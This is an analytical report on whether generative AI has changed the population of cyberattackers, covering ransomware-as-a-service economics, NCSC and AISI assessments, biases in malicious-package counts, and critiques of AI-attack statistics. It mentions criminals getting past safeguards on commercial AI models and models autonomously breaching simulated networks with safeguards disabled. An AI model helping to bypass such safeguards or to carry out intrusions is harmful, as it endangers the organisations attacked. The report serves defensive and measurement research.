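# Has Generative AI Changed Who Carries Out Cyberattacks? What Incident and Threat Intelligence Data Can Show

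## What would it mean for AI to change who carries out cyberattacks?

A cyberattack is a deliberate attempt to break into, disrupt or steal from computer systems. Attackers range from intelligence officers and salaried criminals to hackers for hire, political activists and teenagers running someone else's program. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, governments and security firms have warned that generative AI (software that produces text, code, images or speech on request) will change this mix. Most of the warnings concern newcomers. *The AI shift in cyber risk* (2026), signed by the heads of the Five Eyes cyber agencies (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States), says AI "lowers barriers for malicious actors" and makes attacks faster and more complex. The first claim is about who attacks and the second is about what attackers can do, and the paper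 gives no figures for either. Judging them requires some knowledge of how high the barriers were before generative AI.

### How cybercrime became a trade in services

The first computer criminals needed technical skill. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) describes a very small group of fairly skilled enthusiasts in the 1980s and early 1990s who met on bulletin boards, wrote their own tools and tried them on company and government networks, often with surprising success. The web then attracted many younger would-be hackers, known to insiders as "skids", who ran other people's tools with little idea of how they worked.

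People then began to sell attack tools, but the tools were hard to use and the sellers ended up providing customer support. They could make more money by keeping the tool, running it for the customer and charging for the result. This arrangement, called cybercrime-as-a-service, split a single crime into separate jobs. One group breaks into machines, another rents out networks of hijacked computers, and badly paid staff with almost no technical skill do some of the work.

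Ransomware, malware that locks a victim's files until the victim pays, shows how far the division of labour has gone. *Ransomware, extortion and the cyber crime ecosystem*, a September 2023 white paper from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and National Crime Agency (NCA), traces the whole supply chain. An attacker can rent a "stealer", malware that harvests saved passwords, for hundreds to thousands of dollars a month, or buy stolen logins, typically for under $100. Initial access brokers buy such logins in bulk, pick out the ones that open a company's network, check that they work, look up the company's value in commercial databases and resell the best for thousands of dollars. Attackers can also hire others to do their phishing, the sending of messages that trick people into giving up a password or opening a malicious file. Those who want to do it themselves can buy or rent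 a phishing kit, which contains ready-made messages and the fake login pages they lead to.

The extortion also comes as a package. Under ransomware-as-a-service, operators supply the ransomware and a brand, and affiliates, who may be individuals or crews, carry out the attacks for a share of the ransom. The affiliate logs in to a web portal, generates a copy of the ransomware with its own encryption keys and often negotiates with the victim over the operator's channel. If the victim will not pay, the affiliate can publish the stolen files on the operator's leak site, where the group names victims and threatens to expose their data. Operators used to keep about 45 per cent of the ransom, but competition has pushed that figure down. *Acting in Self-Defense*, a 2025 opinion piece by Williams, puts their typical cut at 30 per cent. Other traders then launder the cryptocurrency.

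Even without AI, it can be hard to say who carried out an attack. When ransomware hit the Royal Mail, press reports named the group LockBit, but LockBit had supplied only the software and the brand. The group at first denied responsibility, then worked out which of its affiliates had carried out the attack. British law treats supplying ransomware and using it as different offences, and the NCSC and NCA warn that investigators often cannot attribute a ransomware incident to a single actor. The attacker population (the people who carry out attacks in a given period, with their number and range of skill) therefore consists mostly of affiliates who work under these brands and are rarely named.

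### Three hypotheses and a null

Warnings about AI tend to combine several different changes. One is a wider pool of attackers, meaning that people who could not attack before now do because AI lowered the barrier to entry. That barrier is the minimum skill, money and contacts a person needs to carry out a working attack. An example would be an office clerk with no technical background who has a chatbot build a convincing login page and the email that goes with it, and who steals his first passwords that week.

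With a higher ceiling, the attackers are the same people as before, but AI lets the skilled ones do things that few or no attackers could do previously. For example, an experienced crew might use a model to search the code of a widely used firewall and find a flaw that its members would never have found themselves.

Higher output is the least dramatic hypothesis. The same attackers use the same methods but get more work done. For example, an affiliate who used to spend a week searching stolen files for something worth threatening to publish has a model summarise them in an afternoon and moves on to the next victim.

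The alternative to all three is the null hypothesis that nothing measurable changed. It holds even if criminals use AI every day, as long as their number, abilities and pace stay within the range in which they would have varied without it.

The hypotheses can be true together, and one can cause another. If skilled criminals build an AI tool that finds software flaws and then rent it out, more low-skilled people can carry out attacks. The changes the hypotheses describe can also push the number of attackers in opposite directions. Hughes and colleagues describe a scenario they call "vibercrime", after "vibe coding", the habit of describing a program to an AI model and accepting whatever code comes back. In that scenario, one coder can look after many more projects than before, and a criminal business needs far fewer staff. If that effect outweighed the arrival of newcomers, the number of attacks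 would rise while the number of attackers fell.

It is sometimes hard to tell higher output from a higher ceiling. *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams* (Witts, 2026) reports that a senior NCSC official, speaking at a London conference in June 2026, described government defenders using the latest models to find vulnerabilities that would previously have taken "weeks or months". An attacker's use of the models in this way would count as higher output if the attacker would otherwise have spent that time, and as a higher ceiling if nobody would have.

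We cannot tell these possibilities apart from a rise in attacks alone, because the number of attacks depends on more than the number of attackers. Williams takes a 126 per cent jump in ransomware incidents in the first quarter of 2025 as proof that AI has made less sophisticated people more dangerous. But the same jump could have happened if existing affiliates had worked faster, or if something unrelated to AI had made victims easier to reach that winter.

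### What counts as skill

Hughes and colleagues, who treat cybercrime groups as small technology start-ups, argue that coding and development are "fairly marginal skills in the cybercrime ecosystem" and that logistical, administrative and entrepreneurial skills count for more. If so, this weakens the case that generative AI widens the pool of attackers, because much of that case rests on the unstated assumption that programming is the main obstacle. Criminals rarely invent anything technical. They adapt new classes of flaw and new attack techniques that come mainly from academics, security companies and government agencies.

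According to the NCSC and NCA, writing ransomware is not technically challenging. One seller listed the source code of the Dharma ransomware for as little as $2,000, and the code of LockBit 3.0 and Conti, two of the most damaging families, leaked publicly. Criminals do not need to discover unknown flaws either, because many organisations are slow to install security updates. In most cases, a working exploit (code that takes advantage of a flaw) circulates on criminal forums within a week of the update that fixes the flaw.

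Other abilities are harder to buy. Attackers have to choose victims who can pay. They also have to get from the first hijacked machine to the rest of the network without setting off alarms, and the NCSC and NCA note that many criminals are not expert at this. Larger groups must manage staff and money as well. The group behind Conti paid most of its operators salaries plus commission, and it fell into trouble in early 2022 because its leader left with most of the money and the rest could not make payroll. Attackers also need to avoid the police. The DarkSide brand, which the FBI linked to the attack on the Colonial Pipeline in the United States, collapsed after law enforcement seized the cryptocurrency of the affiliate responsible.

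Contacts also matter, and a chatbot does not provide them. Small groups that buy ransomware code outright tend to have less skill and smaller ransoms, and the NCSC and NCA report that they often lack the connections to join more profitable arrangements.

Suppose a working attack takes several abilities, and an attacker must either have or buy each one. Making one of these abilities easier to get lets in only people who lacked that one alone. If attack code was already free or sold for a modest sum, few people were kept out only because they lacked code. A tool that writes code could therefore be very useful to existing attackers while leaving the barrier to entry about where it was.

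This reasoning is strong for a chatbot that writes malware. It is considerably weaker for a system that can find its own way through a company's network, because affiliates still had to do some of that work themselves even with rented tools.

### Where the expectation of a wider pool came from

The most careful official forecast is the NCSC's *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, published in January 2024 and covering roughly the next two years. The agency concluded that AI would "almost certainly" increase the volume and impact of attacks, using the highest level on its fixed probability scale. It also rated the expected "uplift", or improvement over what attackers could already do, by type of attacker and stage of attack. The ratings, from lowest to highest, are minimal uplift, moderate uplift, uplift and significant uplift.

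| Stage of attack | Most capable states | Organised crime, other capable states and their suppliers | Novice criminals, hackers for hire, activists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researching the target | Moderate uplift | Moderate uplift | Uplift |
| Phishing and other deception, passwords | Uplift | Uplift | Significant uplift, from a low base |
| Malware and exploits | Realistic possibility of uplift | Minimal uplift | Moderate uplift, from a low base |
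| Moving through the network | Minimal uplift | Minimal uplift | No uplift |
| Taking data out | Uplift | Uplift | Uplift |

The right-hand column shows novices gaining the most, and many later claims about lowered barriers come from this. But the entries measure how much attackers improve, not how skilled they are. A beginner whose phishing improves significantly "from a low base" may still be far worse at it than an established gang. The NCSC also expected AI to give novices no help with moving through a network after breaking in. It expected only attackers with good training data, expertise and money to manage more sophisticated uses, and thought those uses unlikely before 2025.

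The agency also proposed that more attacks, and more complex and damaging ones, would indicate that attackers had used AI effectively. This test is too lenient, because a leaked ransomware program or a fall in the price of stolen logins would also produce more attacks. Either would be a confounder, something other than AI that changed in the same period and could explain the increase.

In May 2025, the NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* extended the agency's forecast. The agency now expected the largest gains for experts to come in finding and exploiting flaws, including "zero-days", for which no fix exists yet. It expected novices to benefit indirectly. Skilled criminals would get past the safeguards on commercial AI models and sell the resulting tools as a service, which would help beginners with opportunistic information gathering and disruption, again from a low base.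 On this forecast, AI would reach novices through the existing market for cybercrime services. The agency judged fully automated advanced attacks unlikely before 2027.

Ministers soon used stronger language. In April, Kendall and Jarvis (2026) wrote in *Open letter to businesses on AI cyber threats* that the most serious attacks had long depended on "a small number of highly skilled criminals" and that this "is now shifting". Their evidence was the test results of new AI models. Kate, an NCSC technical director, instead described what attackers had been doing, in a 2026 interview with Grant Powell for BCS, the British professional body for computing. She said AI lowers the barrier to entry and speeds attackers up, but the NCSC had not yet seen a material shift in sophistication. Some recent attacks on software suppliers, which investigators believed to be "vibe coded", were discovered quickly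 and failed because the attackers did not know the field well enough. If she is right, those cases are evidence that a wider range of people are attempting attacks, but much weaker evidence that a wider range are succeeding.

The case against the forecasts is that criminal services had already reduced the skill needed for attacks, as AI was expected to do. Before the later warnings, Tom Tugendhat, then the UK's security minister, wrote in his foreword to the 2023 white paper that "an advanced knowledge of computing is no longer needed" to cause havoc, because of ransomware-as-a-service. In its foreword, the NCA attributed lower barriers to entry to specialisation and easy-to-use tools. Williams argues the opposite, citing criminal chatbots such as FraudGPT and WormGPT at about $200 a month and start-up costs often under $500. But a few hundred dollars could already buy stolen logins or a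 month's use of a cheaper infostealer. Hughes and colleagues read thousands of criminal forum threads and found that beginners got little from AI coding tools compared with the ready-made scripts already in circulation.

Direct experiments on people are scarce. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* compared participants with and without access to AI. Among those who completed a challenge, novices were 2.2 times faster with AI, and technically trained people were 1.4 times faster. The sample and the effect were both too small for statistical significance, and half of those with AI ran into refusals from the model. The speedups also include only people who finished, so they measure output. Measuring the barrier to entry would require comparing how many novices finish with and without AI.

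### Which AI, and when

All of this depends on the date, because "AI" in a warning from 2023 means something very different from "AI" in one from late 2026. The early chatbots answered questions and produced snippets of code, which the user had to copy, run and fix. Hughes and colleagues liken them to a replacement for cheat sheets and programmers' help forums.

With coding agents, which came into wide use in 2025, the user no longer has to run every piece of code by hand. Developers train a model to output commands such as "read this file" or "write this file" alongside its code. A surrounding program carries out each command, returns the result to the model and prompts it for the next step until the task is done. Mass adoption of Anthropic's Claude models for this kind of work began in legitimate industry around January 2026, and Hughes and colleagues saw similar adoption on criminal forums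 at about the same time.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, tracks progress by the length of the hacking tasks that a model can complete with 80 per cent reliability. In February 2026, AISI estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Three months earlier, it had estimated a doubling every eight months. Two models from April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then exceeded the faster trend. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network.

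By December the simulated networks were much harder. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a network with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. The two OpenAI models broke it in every completed run, without human help. AISI had switched off their safeguards, so a member of the public would not get the same performance. The NCSC responded that day with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). In 2024 the agency had expected novices to gain nothing from AI when moving through a network.

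Safeguards matter less for models that anyone can download and alter. In July 2026 AISI found that the best of these trailed the closed models by four to seven months on hacking tasks, compared with six to ten months previously. If that gap held for the April models, downloadable equivalents would have arrived between August and November 2026.

Most published data on attacks end before then. The forum threads that Hughes and colleagues collected are unusually recent, running to 10 July 2026. Most other records lag further behind because intrusions take time to discover, investigate and report. Evidence from 2023 to 2025 concerns chatbots and the first coding agents. There is so far almost no record of attacks to examine for the models that solved Zero Energy.

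## How does an attack become a number in a report?

Several people handle each attack before it becomes a statistic, which delays the record, and any of them can lose the attack or count it twice. In an invented but ordinary case, an affiliate of a ransomware group spends an evening trying stolen logins at forty companies, and one login gives access to the network of a furniture wholesaler with sixty staff.

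Most of the other thirty-nine attempts are recorded only in logs that nobody reads. But if one of those companies buys its protection from a large security firm, the firm may count every rejected login as a separate attack, so one man's evening of attempts can add several hundred attacks to the firm's yearly total.

Somebody at the wholesaler first has to notice the attack. If the affiliate only copies files and leaves, the company may never find out, and an IT contractor who sees a server malfunctioning may simply reinstall it. If the affiliate instead encrypts everything and leaves a ransom note, the owner decides whom to tell. She may pay and keep quiet, or she may tell the police, her insurer and the data protection regulator, each of whom opens a separate file. The affiliate also has some control over what gets recorded, because ransomware groups mostly name victims who refuse to pay.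 Leak sites therefore list more companies when fewer victims pay, even if the number of attacks stays the same.

Next, someone classifies the incident. The police officer who takes the call may file it as blackmail, the consultants who rebuild the network will probably call it ransomware, and an analyst who traces the stolen login to a fake email may count it as phishing. Finally, a security firm publishing its annual report may leave out small companies or cases that its clients want to keep private. It may also add names from leak sites, which its competitors copy too. The same break-in can therefore appear in the published totals several times or not at all.

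### Four factors and one total

The whole chain reduces to a product:

*recorded attacks = attackers × attempts per attacker × success rate × visibility*

Attempts per attacker is the total number of attempts divided by the number of attackers. The success rate is successful attacks divided by attempts, and visibility is recorded attacks divided by successful ones. Multiplying these three by the number of attackers gives the number of recorded attacks, so the equation is true by definition for any dataset of successful attacks. Double counting raises visibility, which can therefore exceed 100 per cent. For a dataset of attempts, such as blocked emails, the equation omits the success rate.

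If 1,000 attackers each make ten attempts in a year, one attempt in twenty succeeds, and half of the successes are recorded, the records will contain 250 successful attacks. If that number rises to 375 the next year, any of the following could be the reason.

| | Attackers | Attempts each | Success rate | Visibility | Recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 1,000 | 10 | 5% | 50% | 250 |
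| More attackers | 1,500 | 10 | 5% | 50% | 375 |
| Busier attackers | 1,000 | 15 | 5% | 50% | 375 |
| More successful attackers | 1,000 | 10 | 7.5% | 50% | 375 |
| Better records | 1,000 | 10 | 5% | 75% | 375 |
| Half the attackers, three times as busy | 500 | 30 | 5% | 50% | 375 |

Nobody can tell from the totals which row is true. The last row resembles the "vibercrime" scenario of Hughes and colleagues. A higher ceiling on what attackers can do hardly shows up in a count, because a crew that breaks into a bank nobody could break into before adds one to the total, the same as a teenager who guesses a dentist's password.

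Because the factors multiply, their growth compounds. Logarithms make the accounting easier, since the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms:

*Δ ln(recorded) = Δ ln(attackers) + Δ ln(attempts per attacker) + Δ ln(success rate) + Δ ln(visibility)*

Here Δ means the change from one period to the next. If each of the four factors grows by 20 per cent, each adds 0.18 to the right-hand side. The sum is 0.73, which means the total rises by 107 per cent. A rise of 23 per cent in each factor would be enough to produce the 126 per cent jump in ransomware incidents that Williams put down to AI.

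A single equation can't determine four unknowns, so an analyst needs separate evidence on the other three factors to work out how the number of attackers changed. Errors in that evidence also compound. If each of the three estimates could be off by a factor of 1.2, the answer could be off by a factor of about 1.7, which is more than the 1.5-fold rise from 250 to 375.

The factors also affect one another. Suppose AI brings in 1,000 newcomers who try as often as existing attackers but succeed in only 1 per cent of attempts. The number of attackers doubles, but the average success rate falls to 3 per cent, so the recorded total rises only from 250 to 300. This is plausible, given the failed "vibe coded" attacks that the NCSC described. Clumsy beginners may also get caught more often, which would raise the total.

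### An eightfold rise in malicious packages

Counts of malicious software packages show how much a total can hide. Programmers assemble most modern software from free components called packages, which they download from public registries. Anyone can publish on npm, the main registry for the JavaScript language, so attackers upload packages that contain malware, often under names close to those of popular ones, and wait for programmers to install them. Sonatype, an American company that sells software to block such packages, regularly publishes counts of them. It includes packages whether or not anyone installs them, so its figures are closer to a count of attempts than of successful attacks.

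In September 2022, two months before ChatGPT came out, Sonatype (2022) announced that it had identified more than 55,000 new malicious packages over the past year. For 2025, Sonatype reported 454,648 in its *2026 State of the Software Supply Chain* (2026), 8.3 times as many. But a month after the 2022 announcement, Sonatype's full annual report gave 88,000 for 2022, according to the technology news site The Stack (2022). Measured from that figure, the increase is 5.2-fold.

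A single campaign accounts for 37 per cent of the 2025 total. Sonatype's *Open Source Malware at the Gate* lists it as IndonesianFoods, with 169,538 packages, produced by a program that created a new one every seven seconds. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, describes what appears to be the same campaign in *Amazon Inspector detects over 150,000 malicious packages linked to token farming campaign*. AWS says the packages were meant to exploit tea.xyz, a scheme that rewards open source developers with cryptocurrency tokens. They contained no overtly malicious code, but they listed one another as components, which made each look in demand. Sonatype thinks that only some of them exploited the scheme and that most were meant to overwhelm detection. In either case, the volume came from running a program in a loop. A short script would be enough for that, though AI may have helped someone write it.

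The self-replicating campaigns of 2025 added 171,740 packages, or 43 per cent of the increase from the 2022 figure of 55,000. Much of the rest is also less harmful than "malicious" suggests. Sonatype classified 55.9 per cent of the 2025 packages as "repository abuse", which covers token farming and spam links, and 27.5 per cent as "potentially unwanted applications", which include empty packages and careless demos. Without these two categories, about 75,000 packages remain, which is between the two totals for 2022.

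This does not show that the number of serious attacks stayed the same, because the older totals were inflated too. In a presentation, Brian Fox, Sonatype's co-founder and chief technology officer, traced how a trick called "dependency confusion" spread in early 2021. An attacker publishes a package under the same name as a company's private one, so that the company's tools fetch the wrong package. Sonatype had found 575 copycat packages by 22 February, when the technology press was covering the trick widely, and more than 10,000 by 15 March. The Stack gives 12,000 as the total for the whole of 2021. Most of that year's count therefore came from a burst of copycat packages that followed the publicity, more than a year and a half before ChatGPT was released.

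### What the counting adds

Some of the rise may come from how Sonatype counts, and the same biases affect nearly every source on cyberattacks.

Definitions change between editions of a report. In Sonatype's *2024 in Open Source Malware*, 24.21 per cent of the year's malware consisted of clean placeholders, which registries often put up after removing a suspect package. The placeholders were harmless, although programmers may have downloaded the original packages before the registries replaced them. Sonatype lists no such category for 2025. It also classified the token-farming packages of 2024 as unwanted applications, and those of 2025 as repository abuse. This may partly explain why Sonatype's *Open Source Malware Index Q4 2025* reports a 53,000 per cent rise in repository abuse, since a rise that large is hard to reach unless the category starts out almost empty.

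Sonatype's figures are inconsistent. It attributes nearly 89 per cent of the year's packages to the last quarter, but the share is 87 per cent when calculated from its annual total and 85 per cent when calculated from its comparison with the previous three quarters. It also says that one campaign largely drove the quarter, although the biggest campaign it names accounts for 43 per cent of the quarter's packages.

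Counts also rise as coverage grows. AWS found the token-farming flood after switching on a new detection rule on 24 October 2025, and within three weeks it had reported more than 150,000 packages. If the rule had gone live a year later, the 2025 counts would have been much lower. Sonatype's running total was 1,233,219 packages "since 2019" at the end of 2025. Three months later Sonatype (2026) put it at 1,346,867 "since 2017", a rise of about 113,600, although the company had identified only 21,764 new packages in the quarter. The other 92,000 or so were not new finds from that quarter, and may be older packages that Sonatype added or reclassified.

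A vendor also sees attacks on its own customers most clearly. In the second quarter of 2025, Sonatype (2025) blocked 5,354,199 attacks on customers, 89 per cent of them at financial firms. In the following quarter, according to Sonatype's *Open Source Malware Index Q3 2025*, it blocked 110,270. A few banks whose systems kept requesting the same blocked packages could account for this 98 per cent fall, which does not reflect an equal drop in attackers' activity. In the last quarter, Sonatype logged nearly six times as many new malicious packages as in the rest of the year combined, but blocked attacks rose by only 9 per cent.

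Companies that examine different things and use different rules report very different totals. ReversingLabs, another security company, found more than 10,000 malicious npm packages in 2025, according to Expert Insights' *73% Surge in Malicious Open-Source Packages Signals Supply Chain Trust Crisis*. JFrog, a competitor of Sonatype, counted 177,000 new malicious packages in its 2026 report, according to CIO Influence's *The Hidden Costs of AI at Scale*. Sonatype's total is about 45 times that of ReversingLabs.

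Many tallies also date incidents by when they were reported, which can be years after they began. *Long-Running NPM Malware Campaign Accumulates 40,000 Downloads* (Arghire, 2026) reported in October 2026 on eight packages that attackers had been publishing since August 2023. A tally by report date would place the whole campaign in the period of capable AI agents, although it began when chatbots could do little more than suggest code.

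Finally, the companies that count attacks also sell protection against them. This affects which numbers they put in their headlines, though it does not make those numbers false, and Sonatype publishes many of the caveats that weaken its own headlines. In 2022 its headline number was a 700 per cent average increase in attacks. AI is now the fashionable explanation, and analysts have started to sort their data by it. Sonatype's *Attacking the Assembly Line* calls 2021 to 2023 the period before AI and everything from 2024 the "AI era", and its subtitle credits AI with turning mass spam into precision attacks. But the share of attacks that Sonatype classed as targeted stayed between 2 and 4 per cent through 2024, the first year of that era, and then rose to 47.3 per cent in 2025. Attackers with the new coding agents might have caused the rise, but so might a change in how Sonatype classifies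 packages, which the company lists among the possible influences on its results. Sonatype also writes that its data do not prove that AI caused the rise of more elaborate malware.

### Attacks, groups and people

None of these totals is a count of people. Sonatype's closest measure is its count of advisories, each covering one package or a cluster of packages that probably belong together. The size of the rise depends on which unit is counted.

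| What Sonatype counts | Before | After | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packages, from the announcement of September 2022 | about 55,000 | 454,648 in 2025 | 8.3 times |
| Packages, from the report of October 2022 | 88,000 | 454,648 in 2025 | 5.2 times |
| Advisories | 931 a year, 2021–2023 | 3,430 in 2025 | 3.7 times |
| Distinct malicious payloads, without the largest floods | 2021–2023 | 2024 onwards | more than 1.5 times |

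The advisories make it possible to estimate how much of the growth in packages came from more clusters and how much from larger ones. The number of packages is the number of clusters times the average number of packages in each, so the logarithms of the two growth factors add up to the logarithm of total growth. From 55,000 to 454,648 packages, the natural logarithm rises by 2.11. Growth in the number of clusters accounts for 1.30 of this, and growth in their average size, from about 59 packages to 133, accounts for the other 0.81. The calculation is rough because the baseline for clusters is a three-year average, but it suggests that over a third of the growth came from larger clusters. The rest could reflect more attackers, more campaigns by each attacker, or better detection, and Sonatype says that its detection did improve.

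Counting clusters has the same problem, because a cluster is not necessarily one person. SecurityWeek's *Amazon Detects 150,000 NPM Packages in Worm-Powered Campaign* reports that investigators at first traced roughly 80,000 packages in the IndonesianFoods flood to 18 accounts. One person could have run all 18. In early 2023 a single new npm user, "Zalastax", uploaded nearly 20,000 packages, according to *Software Supply Chain Malware* (2023), a report by the security company Mend. Mend had counted 13,695 malicious packages in the whole of 2022. A comparison of the months before and after ChatGPT's release would therefore show a large increase in attacks, much of it from one account.

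Sometimes the account that publishes a malicious package belongs to a victim. Shai-Hulud, a worm that spread through npm in September 2025, stole legitimate developers' credentials and used them to publish infected versions of their packages. It compromised more than 500 packages within days. A researcher who counted each publisher as an attacker would have included these developers.

Separate incidents can also be the work of one group. AWS's *Amazon identifies North Korean hacker group behind open-source supply chain attacks* links several break-ins at popular npm libraries to a single group that works for North Korea, a connection nobody had made public before. Until then, someone following the news might have counted several attackers. It is just as easy to undercount, since a group's name can cover any number of people. Sonatype attributes more than 800 packages in 2025 to Lazarus, a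 label for North Korean state hackers, but that figure doesn't show whether ten or two hundred people made them. Ransomware brands have the same problem, and affiliates can also move between brands.

Researchers at the data company Databricks came closer to counting actors. They examined about 5,400 malicious npm packages from December 2025 to October 2026, and included a package only if a second source, such as a public advisory or an analyst's review, supported the finding that it was malicious. According to EconoTimes' *Compromised npm packages account for most exposure in study* (2026), the monthly totals varied fifteenfold, and one campaign supplied 78 per cent of the August total. When the researchers counted each campaign as one actor, the spikes disappeared and the rate held steady relative to all packages published on npm. A surge in the number of attackers during those months should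 have been visible in that rate.

The study cannot settle the longer-term question, because it starts three years after ChatGPT's release and has no earlier period for comparison. The rate is also relative, so if npm as a whole grew, the number of actors may have grown with it. Several hundred new publisher accounts appeared each month, and any of them could belong to a newcomer or to an experienced actor using a new name. Statistical methods for estimating the size of a hidden population usually depend on recognising individuals who appear more than once, which is difficult here because npm accounts are free to replace.

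## Are surveys and vendor percentages evidence that attackers use AI?

Newspapers and security companies often report that some percentage of attacks is "AI-powered". Such a figure, if correct, would show how widely attackers use AI. That matters because if hardly any of them use it, AI cannot have let more people carry out attacks or extended what the most capable attackers can do. The figure would not show who the attackers are, because newcomers and experienced criminals can both use AI.

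### The 80 per cent paper

The best-known figure of this kind comes from *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race When 80% of Ransomware Attacks are AI-Driven* (Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues), a working paper dated 10 April 2025. Two of the four authors worked at MIT's Sloan business school and the other two at Safe Security, which sells cyber risk software. They wrote in their summary that "AI drives 80% of the ransomware attacks" in 2023 and 2024.

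The exact figure is 80.83 per cent. Siegel and colleagues labelled eight ransomware groups "AI-enabled", added up the attacks recorded for those groups (2,272), and divided by 2,811, which they called the total number of recorded ransomware events. They describe no check of whether AI played a part in any individual attack.

| Group | Attacks in 2024 | Labelled "AI-enabled" | Source cited beside the label |
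|---|---|---|---|
| LockBit | 815 | Yes | US government advisory on the group |
| RansomHub | 548 | Yes | US government advisory on the group |
| Play | 340 | No | |
| Akira | 314 | Yes | Web article predicting AI-driven attacks in 2025 |
| Medusa | 199 | No | |
| BlackBasta | 189 | Yes | US government advisory on the group |
| ALPHV | 155 | Yes | US government advisory on the group |
| Cactus | 93 | Yes | Security firm's account of detecting the group |
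| DragonForce | 84 | Yes | Web page about an attack on one company |
| FunkSec | 74 | Yes | Security firm's research on the group's use of AI |
| Total | 2,811 | 2,272 | |

The table combines two lists from the paper. The figure of 2,811 is the sum for ten selected groups, not the total for all ransomware, so the famous percentage is the share of eight groups in a total for ten. The paper's list of ten is headed "AI-associated" groups, and counting all ten as AI users would have given 100 per cent. The paper also states that the top ten groups account for almost 80 per cent of all ransomware attacks, which cannot be true if these ten make up the whole total. The same division for 2023 gives 82.2 per cent, so by this method AI's share of attacks fell slightly between 2023 and 2024, although the paper describes AI's role as growing.

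The inference that a group's attacks were AI-driven because the group used AI is just as weak. By that reasoning, all 815 LockBit attacks would count as AI-driven if one LockBit programmer had asked a chatbot to fix a line of code. Affiliates carried out those attacks, so even solid evidence about LockBit's operators would reveal little about how an affiliate broke in.

The evidence for the labels is thin. The paper quotes nothing about AI from the government advisories, and a prediction about 2025 cannot show that Akira used AI in 2024. Only the research on FunkSec, by the security company Check Point, clearly concerns a group's use of AI, and FunkSec carried out 2.6 per cent of the 2,811 attacks. The paper also includes a longer table of 29 "AI-powered" actors, citing a Microsoft article and a public list on the code-sharing site GitHub. The table lists each actor's types of attack, such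 as phishing or data theft, but not what any of them did with AI.

The paper also treats clever behaviour as a sign of AI. Its examples include REvil, a ransomware family whose users set ransoms according to the victim's finances, and LockBit, which often encrypts files at night or at weekends. People can do both without AI. The paper even calls WannaCry and NotPetya, two self-spreading programs from 2017, examples of "AI-powered" attacks.

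Two security researchers, Kevin Beaumont and Marcus Hutchins, publicly criticized the paper. Beaumont called it "almost complete nonsense", according to TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward* (2025), and objected that it gave no evidence for describing nearly every major ransomware group as using AI. He monitors many of those groups and said the claim was untrue. Hutchins wrote that the paper never explained how it determined that a group used AI, and that its definition covered any group known to use AI for anything. He had tracked many of the groups in his job and said that they did not use AI. Several had disappeared before 2023.

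The missing evidence for the eight labels undermines the 80.83 per cent figure directly. The objection about defunct ransomware matters less, because ransomware such as REvil appears among the paper's examples but not in its count, and removing it would leave the figure unchanged. Beaumont and Hutchins rely on their own monitoring, which readers have to trust, and it is hard to tell from outside that a group never uses a chatbot. Pixel Envy's *MIT Sloan Quietly Shelves A.I. Ransomware Study* also quotes Beaumont's point that incident responders still find attackers getting in with stolen passwords and through unpatched devices. That is good evidence that attackers' ways of getting in have not changed, though an attacker who logs in with a stolen password could still use a model afterwards.

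Critics also alleged a conflict of interest. Techzine reported that two MIT professors sat on the board of Safe Security, which was funding the collaboration. The title page names the two authors who worked for the company, but the paper contains no statement of interests. The paper recommends automated, AI-driven measurement of cyber risk, and the source it cites for this is an article on Safe Security's website about the company's own product.

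MIT Sloan took the paper down later in 2025, with a note that it was "being updated based on some recent reviews". Michael Siegel, the lead author, told reporters that the main points were that AI use in ransomware is increasing and that "we should find a way to measure it". His second point is an admission that the paper had not measured it. MIT Sloan also rewrote its blog post about the research, Church's *AI cyberattacks and three pillars for defense*, which no longer mentions the paper's findings.

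By then the figure had spread, and its wording had become stronger. The body of the paper attributes the attacks to "threat actors utilizing AI". According to Briefly's *MIT Sloan shelves paper about AI-driven ransomware*, the blog post was originally titled "80 percent of ransomware attacks now use artificial intelligence". Sivesind (2025), in *When Ransomware Meets AI*, told security professionals that AI had "powered" the attacks. The claim also came up at a conference held by MIT's own cybersecurity group, according to the MIT CAMS summary of the event.

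### What a victim can know

Surveys avoid the problem of labelling whole groups, because each respondent answers for their own organisation. Semperis (2026), which sells tools for protecting and restoring login systems, published its annual ransomware survey in October 2026. CBS News' *AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks, new report finds* (2026) gives a share of attacks in its headline, but opens by reporting that criminals had used AI in attacks on 84 per cent of the surveyed victims.

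The share of victims who have faced AI can differ greatly from the share of attacks that used it, because some victims suffer more than one attack. Suppose that 84 of 100 victims each suffer one attack that uses AI, and the other 16 each suffer five that don't. Then 84 per cent of victims have faced AI, but only 84 of the 164 attacks, or 51 per cent, used it. Semperis has not always kept the two separate. The web page for an earlier edition of its *Ransomware Risk Report* announced that 87 per cent of ransomware attacks had targeted login systems, although the data were survey answers from IT and security professionals.

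Proofpoint (2026), a company best known for email security, gives more detail about its method. It surveyed 953 full-time security professionals in 12 countries between March and April 2026. Its announcement gives percentages for respondents whose organisations had suffered a ransomware attack, but not the number of people in that group. Of these respondents, 28 per cent said AI had significantly increased the attack's effectiveness and 37 per cent said it had done so somewhat, a total of 65 per cent. Another 9 per cent reported no evidence of AI. The announcement does not account for the remaining 26 per cent, who may have seen AI make no difference or may not have known.

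As with the MIT paper, the wording became stronger as the finding was repeated. The page for Proofpoint's *2026 AI-Era Ransomware Report* (2026) changed "said" to "confirmed" in describing victims' reports that AI had helped. Greenberg (2026), in the headline *AI Enhanced Two Thirds of Ransomware Attacks*, applied the two-thirds figure to attacks instead of victims. Palmer (2026), in *Two-Thirds of Ransomware Victims Say AI Boosted Attack Effectiveness*, applied it to victims but quoted Proofpoint's conclusion that evidence of AI was "the norm, not the exception".

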